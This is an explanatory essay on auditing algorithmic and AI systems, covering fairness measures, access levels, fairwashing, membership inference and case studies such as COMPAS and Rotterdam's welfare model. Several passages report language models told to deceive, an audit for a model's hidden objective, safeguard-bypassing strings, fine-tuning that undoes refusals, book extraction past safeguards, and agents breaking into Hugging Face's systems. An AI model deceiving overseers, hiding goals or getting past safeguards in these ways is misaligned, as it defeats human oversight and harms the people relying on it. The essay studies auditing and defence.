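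People can still disagree about which measure matters more. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the false-positive rate, because it is the risk of suffering for a crime they would not commit. A judge who sees only the score has more use for the PPV. Reviewers who call a model fair or unfair therefore have to state which measure they used and why. Busuioc and colleagues blame secrecy for the failure to settle whether COMPAS is biased. Disclosing the formula would answer some questions, such as how much weight a past arrest carries, but it would not settle which measure of fairness matters more.

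Both sides also relied on criminal charges as their measure of reoffending. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing, and some predictions about Black defendants counted as correct only because of it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of problem with medical costs. They could check costs against blood tests and diagnoses, but no similar record exists of crimes for which no one is caught.

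### How often reviews succeed

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that software from the company PredPol predicted more crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the same outlet checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% were right. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess investigated the models of Avon and Somerset Police in England.

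But such stories don't establish how often reviews find serious faults, because nobody has counted the reviews. Five successes could have come from reviews of ten models or a thousand. A newspaper is unlikely to publish an investigation that found a model working as advertised. Contracted auditors may have many unpublished reports that found nothing serious, or alarming ones that their clients chose not to release.

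Reviewers also don't pick models at random. They look where they already suspect a problem, which makes faults seem more common than they are. They also look where they can get data. Florida's public records law gave reviewers access to COMPAS data, and Michigan's researchers had the sepsis scores in their own hospital's computers. A company with a badly flawed model may have refused all access, so the models that outsiders examine could be better than the rest. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

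A review that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The contractor's reviewer in the West Midlands suggested improvements to a model in which the team later found fatal coding errors. If the team had never found them, the review would have looked like a success. Outsiders' discoveries tend to become public, while developers usually correct their own mistakes quietly, so published cases can't show which group finds more. Amsterdam and the West Midlands are exceptions because both disclosed what their own staff had found.

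The West Midlands committee has published its minutes for years, but it is still hard to evaluate. Oswald, who chairs the committee, writes in *Bridging the gap* that its impact had not been fully assessed until a recent report. *Ethical review to support responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* used 26 interviews, among other methods, to study the committee's influence. Interviews can show whether the police took the advice seriously, but they cannot reveal a fault that neither the police nor the committee noticed.

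A better estimate would need a random sample of models in use. Developers would first record the faults they already knew about. Reviewers would then examine every model in the sample and publish the results, even if they found nothing. Someone would also have to follow the models for several years to learn what the reviewers had missed. A cheaper method is to plant faults in test models and count how many the reviewers find, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

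## How much access a reviewer needs

The access a reviewer needs depends on the fault. Scores and patients' records were enough to expose the weakness of Epic's sepsis alerts, but slides and a briefing note could hardly have revealed the coding errors in the West Midlands violence model. However, nobody knows in advance which faults a model has, and companies usually prefer to show as little as they can.

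### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, in which a reviewer sees only a model's outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. An auditor could send a chatbot thousands of requests without finding the string of odd characters that bypasses its safeguards. Such testing can prove that a fault exists, but not that the model has none.

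An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the output furthest in a harmful direction, so she can search for failures instead of guessing. People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed-weight models, by developing them on open-weight models first.

A reviewer with more than query access can also train the model further. Developers teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo this almost completely. A reviewer who can only send queries sees the refusal and does not learn whether the dangerous knowledge is still there. That matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or someone might steal them.

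Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor can send it queries and see whether it does so in those conversations. If she can also read the model's internal values and finds nothing in them that separates conservative users from liberal ones, she has stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently. Some problems are easier to see in the training data than in the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked.

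Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets, and that a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management. When Google lobbied the EU on its draft AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than looking at its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They think secure access arrangements can make leaks unlikely, and point out that AI companies already take a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

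Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to the developers' worries. They want every auditor to have at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Black-box access reveals no code or training data, it is fairly cheap, and the same test still works after the developer redesigns the model. It also produces evidence about the model itself. A flaw in the training data suggests what might be wrong, but the auditor still has to test the model, because two developers could train very different models on the same data.

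Cen and Alur accept that querying a model will not reveal its developer's intentions or carelessness. Around 2017, one of the training objectives for Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training objectives might have questioned the weight given to angry reactions much earlier.

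The two sides are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Both want auditors to test the model itself, and both see uses for deeper access. Cen and Alur would add it when a particular question requires it, while Casper and colleagues think any audit meant to be thorough should include it. Casper and colleagues also fear that if companies get used to black-box audits, regulators will come to accept them as the standard. Brundage and colleagues take a position between the two and would set access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence readers want to place in it.

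### How many queries it takes to measure a gap

For a fairness gap, the number of queries can matter much more than the depth of access. Suppose the bank's loan model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor doesn't know these rates, so she submits a random sample of realistic applications from each group and counts the approvals. Her estimate of the gap has a margin of error, which for 95% confidence is roughly

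1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications. With 50 applications per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0048 + 0.0050), or about 19 percentage points. If she happens to find a gap of exactly ten points, the true figure could plausibly be anything from 29 points in favour of men to nine in favour of women. With 1,000 applications per group, the margin shrinks to about four points, and she can be fairly sure that the bank approves men more often.

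To halve the margin, she needs four times as many applications. She also needs enough from the smaller group. If only 200 of her 2,000 applications came from women, the margin would be about seven points instead of four.

Having the weights would not reduce this margin directly, because it comes from which applicants happen to be in the sample. The weights would help if the bank had limited her to 100 queries, because she could run her own copy of the model as often as she liked, though she would still have to find enough realistic applications.

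Regulators can easily get this wrong. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" result, but according to Cen and Alur they leave key parts of that requirement unclear. The rules also exclude applicants whose sex or ethnicity the employer has only inferred, which makes the sample smaller. An auditor with 50 applicants per group would usually find no statistically significant difference even if the true gap were ten percentage points, and the employer could present this result as evidence that the tool is fair. If the law instead presumed the tool to be unfair until the employer proved otherwise, even a perfectly fair tool might fail with so few applicants, because the auditor could not rule out a large gap. Cen and Alur compare the choice of which presumption to use to the burden of proof in a trial.

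### An experiment with simulated auditors

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much auditors benefit from access to a model. They varied the auditors' data, computing power and level of access to the model. The auditors were "probes", small neural networks each trained on labelled examples to carry out one audit task.

At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added more and more of the hidden layers, the intermediate steps between input and output, starting with those closest to the output. Probes with more data were given more queries or conversations, and those with more computing power were larger.

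In the fairness task, the probes had to estimate a model's fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on invented data, deliberately making some fairer than others, and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. Deeper access reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. More queries reduced it by four to ten points when the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by two to ten points. As in the loan example, the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model.

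In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received a query but returned the model's response to a different one. A bank would be doing the same if it received an application that its model would refuse, and reported the model's decision on a similar applicant whom it would approve. To make the false answers look plausible, Goyal and colleagues picked substitutes that were close to the original query and had a similarly confident score. The probes had to tell these false answers from honest ones.

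The score for this task is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the study of Epic's sepsis model. Here it measures the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Probes given only the final predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the word "approved" doesn't indicate which application it belongs to. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer closest to the output another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05, presumably because it keeps details of the query that later layers have lost. The probes needed access to the model's internals to detect this kind of cheating at all, but even with full access they averaged only about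 0.69 and missed a lot of it.

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Their average AUROC depended on both access and data:

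| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than 2,900 extra conversations did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. If other audits work the same way, a developer could give reviewers most of the benefit by revealing one layer instead of the whole model.

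The results differed across the four models, however. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, access to deeper layers kept improving scores, and more data could make up for missing access. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma might leave auditors of Mistral's model with too little access.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. In some new conversations, a user mentioned a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. When probes had access to hidden layers, more training data usually made their scores on new lies slightly worse,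 perhaps because they had learned to recognise the effects of being told to deceive rather than deception in general. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would be far too confident, because a model that deceives people in practice is unlikely to do it the way her training examples did.

The results for fairness and manipulation come from tiny models with five inputs and three small hidden layers. They show what can happen, but the figures may be quite different for a bank's model with hundreds of inputs. The lie-detection task used realistic models but artificial lies. A better method might score higher with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what auditors could achieve.

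The experiment tests only part of Casper and colleagues' argument. The probes read hidden layers, but they could not train the models further, calculate attacks from the weights, or read training data and internal documents. Deeper layers helped only a little in the fairness task, which is a good reason not to demand them for a simple count of approvals but weak evidence about what an audit for dangerous knowledge needs. Real auditors may also get less access than any of the probes had. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, for example, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

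### Fairwashing

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, which is true only if the company lets the auditor test the same model that its customers use and answers her honestly. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

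In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They imagined a company that has to explain its decisions to an auditor or to people suing it. The company shows them a short list of rules instead of the real model. The rules make nearly the same decisions as the model but look fairer. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such lists, penalising disagreement with the real model and large fairness gaps.

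Aïvodji and colleagues tried the program on US census records, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model had a gap between men and women of 0.13. The program found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 0.058. In an automated audit of both, sex was the second most important input to the model and the least important in the list. On data about reoffending, the program more than halved a gap of 0.17, but the rules agreed with the model on only about 75% of cases, which might make an auditor suspicious.

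Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income and where its predictions for similar people showed a gap between the sexes. For every one of these women, the program found rules that gave the same result but showed no such gap among similar people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, and leave out that she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favoured group.

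Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading set of rules can also fit cases, and even other models, that it was not built to explain. An auditor therefore cannot count on exposing it by asking about a few more applicants. But if she can query the real model, she can ignore the explanation and count the decisions herself, which in the census example would reveal the gap of 0.13. Against this kind of fairwashing, black-box access is much better than a company's own account of its model.

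It is much weaker if the company falsifies the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum number of answers a company would have to change. This is the part of the gap it wants to hide, multiplied by the number of queries from the smaller group. In an audit with 200 queries per group, the company could hide one percentage point by changing two answers. In the loan example, with 1,000 applications per group, the bank could hide its entire ten-point gap by approving 100 women whom it would normally refuse. The large sample protects the auditor from chance errors, but a dishonest bank can still hide the gap by changing more answers.

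Godinot and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta did something similar in Japan, where regulators searched its public ad library for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

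A bank has several ways to mislead an auditor, and each calls for a different check:

| What the bank fakes | How it might do so | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Presents simple rules that look fairer than the model | Queries to the real model |
| The records | Selects past applications with similar outcomes for men and women | A sample that the auditor draws from the complete files |
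| The answers | Approves more women when it recognises an audit | Secret test applications, or a look at the model's internal values |
| The model | Passes the audit, then switches to a less fair model | Repeated checks of the model that customers use |

The bank can mislead the auditor using only real records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes a way to select a sample that looks fair and still closely resembles the full data. The paper refers to an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them.

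Switching models after an audit is hard to prevent, however much access the auditor has on the day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that keeps every answer the auditor has checked but is free to change the rest. If the bank had 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants and the auditor checked 2,000 of them, their formula implies that the bank could afterwards widen the gap by at least 70 percentage points. This is a worst case, and a bank that suddenly refused most women would attract attention without an audit, but one that widened the gap by five points could easily go unnoticed. Checking more applicants leaves less room for such changes, and checking the model again later would help more.

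An auditor can check for false answers by including applications whose true answers she already knows. She could first submit some applications as an ordinary customer and later include the same ones in the official audit. Suppose the bank falsifies 100 of 2,000 answers, chosen more or less at random, and the auditor secretly knows the true answers to 20. The chance that at least one of her 20 was falsified is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She doesn't need access to the weights, but the check only works if the bank can't tell which applications she already knows about.

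*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that an auditor must keep her expectations secret, because a company that knows them can always find answers that both look fair and match them. Checking a model against a public dataset therefore gives a regulator little protection. Godinot and colleagues suggest making the company answer a much longer list of queries and secretly retrieving only some of the answers, so that the company has to falsify answers throughout the list. In their tests, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company, but the chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the data.

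All these defences depend on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company and reports answers the model never gave. Giving that auditor deeper access would not help.

No one knows how often companies deceive auditors. Companies can also mislead by accident, as Meta may have done when it shared faulty data with academics studying its platforms. But a regulator has to choose the terms of an audit before knowing whether the company is honest. The regulator could reasonably start with many queries, some of them secret, and demand a look inside the model if the answers don't match.

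### A search for a hidden objective

Fairness audits begin with a definite question, but an auditor may also have to find out, without being told what to look for, whether a model has learned to pursue a goal its users don't know about. Samuel Marks and co-authors studied this problem with an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues, reviewers with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only use the model through its API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, did not.

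This supports Casper and colleagues more directly than the experiment with probes does, because the reviewers had to discover the problem instead of measuring one that someone had already named. But it is only one game, and Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without it. The successful reviewers also had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show whether either alone would have been enough, which matters to a developer willing to share only one.

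## How disclosure can expose personal data

Developers often refuse to show outsiders their training data because it contains information about people, but other material can still reveal what was in it. Suppose a bank keeps its records of past borrowers secret and publishes only its loan model, some statistics and an explanation of each refusal. Someone might still discover that a particular man once borrowed from the bank, or that it turned down his neighbour.

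### How a model or a table can identify someone

A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. If the loan model's prediction for one man is correct and unusually confident, his record may have been in the training data. Membership inference uses such differences to work out whether a given person's record was there. It works best on a model that has overfitted, meaning it has learned the peculiarities of individual records instead of patterns that also hold for other people.

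Language models can reveal more because they produce text. If a letter or a phone number was in the training data, the model may repeat it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation.

Ordinary statistics can also identify people. Suppose the bank publishes approval rates by village and age, and only one person over 70 applied from a certain village. If the approval rate is 0%, her neighbours can work out that the bank refused her. Larger groups are safer, but less so if the bank keeps updating its figures. If a table shows 31 approvals out of 40 applications in May and 31 out of 41 in June, anyone who knows who applied in June also knows that the bank refused that person. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) mentions a 2008 genetics study in which Homer and co-authors showed that they could use aggregate figures alone to detect whether a person's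 DNA was part of a dataset.

Revealing that someone's record was in a model's training data can harm them, depending on what the records have in common. If an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients' records, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. If a bank trains a model on its borrowers' records, knowing this reveals only that the person once took out a loan there, unless every record came from a customer who had missed payments.

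### What a positive result means

Suppose a membership test flags 10% of members (people whose records were in the training data) and 1% of non-members. If m is the share of members among the people tested, the chance that a flagged person is a member is

0.10 × m / (0.10 × m + 0.01 × (1 − m))

The probability that a person flagged by a membership test is a member of the training data is the test's positive predictive value, a measure also used in the dispute over COMPAS. It depends on the share of candidates who are members. Consider a test that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, testing 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so a flagged person is a member with a probability of 100/110, or about 91%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, testing 10,000 people flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the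 9,900 non-members, and the probability falls to 10/109, or about 9%.

The danger therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who tests a whole town will mostly get false alarms. But a man who already half suspects that his sister-in-law attends the clinic could become almost certain if the test flags her. If it doesn't, he learns little, because the test misses nine out of ten members.

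False alarms can also hurt people. If an unscrupulous insurer raised the premiums of everyone the test flagged in the town, it would penalise 10 patients and 99 people it had mistaken for patients.

Researchers often test membership inference attacks on sets of candidates where half come from the training data, which makes the results look more alarming than they would in most real situations. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) point out in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that when the training data are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, a test can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

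### Leaks through explanations

Shokri and colleagues studied whether explaining a model's decisions reveals who was in its training data. They first looked at explanations that use a number to show how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output. For a loan applicant, the number might be high for debts and low for the postcode.

The researchers used six datasets: shoppers' purchases, hospital stays in Texas, records of diabetic patients, US census records and two collections of small images. They drew four samples from each dataset and trained a neural network on half of each sample. They then tried to use the network's explanations to tell which half it had been trained on. They repeated this 25 times, for a total of 100 attacks per dataset. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

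The method relies on a side effect of training. A model tends to become sure of its predictions for the training examples, so small changes to them hardly affect the output and the explanation contains low numbers. High numbers suggest that the record is new to the model. The results varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did explanations reveal membership better than guessing? |
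|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Pictures of 100 kinds of object | 97% | 29% | No |
| Pictures of 10 kinds of object | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The models trained on data from diabetic patients and census records had barely overfitted, so there was little to detect. The image models had overfitted badly, but the numbers in the explanations varied too much between images to be useful.

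An attacker who could see the model's full output learned nothing more from the explanation. But a lender may give an applicant only a decision and a reason, which makes the explanation the only source of information beyond the decision itself. The attacks needed a precise number for every input, though, and a sentence such as "your debts are too high for your income" reveals far less.

Attacks on LIME and a similar explanation tool did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect that the attacks failed partly because of a flaw in the tools, which rely on unrealistic inputs. An explanation may protect privacy because it describes the model badly, which also makes it of little use to an applicant.

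The largest leak came from a different kind of explanation, which shows the training records that most influenced a decision. A bank might use it to tell an applicant, "We refused you because of what happened with these five borrowers." Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on about 2,000 records each and requested an explanation of the model's prediction for every training record. When the explanation showed five records, it included the one they had asked about for 63% of the diabetic patients, 21% of the people in the census data and 24% of a set of dog and fish pictures. When it showed only one record, the figures were 33%, 10% and 16%. This kind of leak produces no false alarms, because the explanation contains the training record itself.

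People with unusual records were sometimes at greater risk, because a model has few similar examples and each one influences it more. Five-record explanations revealed every diabetic patient under ten, although each training set had only about four such children. In the census data, they revealed 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people, compared with 21% of white people. Black people in the same data were slightly safer than average, at 16%, so belonging to a minority does not always increase the risk.

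These models were small, and Shokri and colleagues call their findings on minorities preliminary. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports further leaks from explanations that score each input. It also considers a defence called differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. A bank can avoid the worst leak more simply by never using real borrowers as examples.

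### Membership tests on language models

Membership tests work much less well on large language models. The usual reason, given in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), is that developers train these models on more data and go through it fewer times, so each text affects the model less. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that tests by Duan and co-authors did barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion weights. Near-duplicates add to the difficulty. If a news story appears on fifty websites and the developer used forty-nine of the copies, the fiftieth is technically not a member, but this hardly matters because the model was trained on nearly the same text.

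Some earlier studies of membership inference reported an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, explain why these results are unreliable. The earlier studies often used old texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members, so a test could succeed by distinguishing recent texts from old ones.

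Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, avoided this problem by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. To check the match, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the words of each text. It scored 0.50, no better than chance. They then tried 18 membership tests on the models, and the best had an average AUC of only 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were considerably easier to detect than other data.

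The evidence is mixed on whether training data is easier to detect in larger models. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, and then levelled off. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), one test identified training data at 2.5 times the rate of random guessing on a very small model, but this advantage shrank on larger ones.

Hayes and colleagues ran a test that took much more computation. They trained more than 4,000 language models of up to about a billion weights on known subsets of a dataset, to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text in its training data. Under typical training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. Repeating the data raised it from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained one model on half the data twice instead of on all the data once.

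In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly were members. Half of the candidates were members, so a random 1,000 would have included about 500. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about 2% of the test's flags would have been correct.

Members are much easier to identify when a company has fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, fine-tuned three models on three kinds of text. For one of the models, fine-tuned on scientific papers, a test that used only the model's outputs caught 87% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. If one in a hundred candidate texts were a member, about 47% of flagged texts would be members, compared with 9% in the example above. Hospitals and banks are more likely to fine-tune a model on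 their records than to build a large one from scratch, so the private data may well be in the more vulnerable kind of model.

Tan and colleagues also examined the effect of revealing some of a model's internal workings. In their models, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Companies may record the router's choices for debugging or safety audits. When these records were available, the share of members identified rose by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding noise to the records reduced this extra leak, but only by making the records less accurate. Access to a model's internal workings may help an auditor detect more problems, but it can also let her find out more about the people in its training data.

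It is much easier to tell whether a developer used a whole dataset than whether it used one text, because the faint signals from many texts add up. A publisher could use such a test to find out whether a company trained on its archive without permission, and the test need not reveal anything about any one person.

### Memorised text

A model can repeat some of its training data even if membership tests on it mostly fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce copyrighted books in August and September 2025. In their most successful runs with the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. They told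 the companies what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing.

Most of the researchers' attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the models are no longer new. The Harry Potter result is also a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary person, because famous books are quoted all over the internet, unlike a patient's letter. Still, the results show that a company's filters can fail to stop a model from repeating what it has memorised. Filters offer even less protection when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then run the model without the filters.

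*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 generally posed a higher extraction risk than smaller ones, and that tests that count only exact copies miss passages with a word or two changed. This matters for personal data because a medical history copied with a small error still exposes private information.

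Membership (whether a text was in the training data) and memorisation (whether the model can reproduce it) need separate tests. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 texts as training data but could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. The easiest text to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored recipients using 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. Some investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived in a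 home.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model for an investigation with the magazine WIRED. The reporters sent requests to governments across Europe, and it took them nearly two years to get what they needed. Rotterdam first gave them the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After further negotiations, it also gave them the trained model, which no other government had done.

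Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent a file of charts showing how each input was distributed. When the reporters looked at the code behind the charts, they found real rows of data about individual people. The city confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

The city did release personal data, as reported, although the rows did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. Figures in the methodology imply there were roughly 12,700 rows. Each row contained so many details that someone who knew a recipient well might have been able to identify her. Being in the data was also sensitive, because the training data consisted of people the city had previously investigated. The rows did not state who had been found to have broken the rules.

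The reporters moved the data to secure storage and restricted access to it. They consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication. The city asked them to delete it. They argued that the public interest justified using it, and European law has exemptions for journalism.

To test the model, the reporters made copies of the training data in which they changed one characteristic for everybody and left the rest alone. In one copy, for example, everyone was a man, and in another everyone was a woman. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the level for the riskiest 10%:

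- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch.
- Women were 1.25 times as likely to exceed it as men.
- Migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to exceed it as people with the opposite characteristics.

Age affected the scores most, and younger people got higher ones. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam evaluated it itself and found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper that introduced model cards, called its performance "essentially random guessing".

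These results show that the model treated people differently because of their language or sex, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Calculating that would have required the outcomes of the earlier investigations, which the city had withheld to protect privacy. Rotterdam could have calculated error rates by group itself and released only those aggregate figures. Its code included a check for whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

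Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions itself. It had already paused the model in 2021. By then, according to a version of the WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, government-backed external auditors had criticised the model because people could not find out whether it had flagged them and because some of its data might lead to bias.

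Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that the public did not get a full picture of Rotterdam's model until six years after its introduction, and that reporters got the training data only by luck. They may not have needed the real records, because they mostly got similar results when they repeated their tests on invented records that resembled the training data. Rotterdam could have produced such records itself and sent them with the model. That would probably have revealed most of the unfair scoring without exposing the people the city had investigated.

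### A public dataset of images

LAION-5B was an open index of billions of online images with captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* showed that the dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it down. The Decoder reported that LAION later released a new version with 2,236 links removed.

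The investigation began with a tip from another researcher who had looked at keywords in the dataset, according to Fortune (2023). Outsiders could find the material because the dataset was public, but anyone else could also look for it, and developers around the world could copy the links. If LAION had shown the dataset to child-protection groups before releasing it, those groups could have searched it without exposing the victims further. A company with a closed dataset can arrange the same check, but outsiders won't know whether it has.

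### When the audit exposes people

Auditors often have to collect sensitive data. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) shows the problems this causes, using one of the researchers' own audits as an example. The audit tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally between darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Clarifai's software was 19 percentage points less accurate at guessing the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier auditors had criticised over the same task, had gaps of half a point or less. But both had gaps of about 29 points when guessing ages, so they may have fixed mainly what auditors had tested in public.

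To make these comparisons, Raji and colleagues needed as many photographs of Black people as of white people. Black people appeared in only 7% of the photographs in their source dataset but made up half of the test set, so an individual Black celebrity was much more likely to end up in it than a white one. None of the celebrities had agreed to this use of their faces, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. They also had to sort people by ethnicity, partly with labels from fan websites.

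A loan audit can intrude most on the privacy of the people most likely to benefit from it. Suppose a bank has 50,000 applicants, 1,200 of them from an ethnic minority, and the auditor wants 1,000 files from each group to get a reasonably precise estimate. She would read the files of 83% of the minority applicants but only about 2% of the others. If the bank had never recorded ethnicity, it would also have to create a list of applicants' ethnicities, which someone could later steal or misuse.

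Some efforts to include more people in datasets do more harm than the underrepresentation they are meant to address. Raji and colleagues mention a start-up that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of millions of citizens' faces. They also describe how IBM built a more diverse dataset using photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

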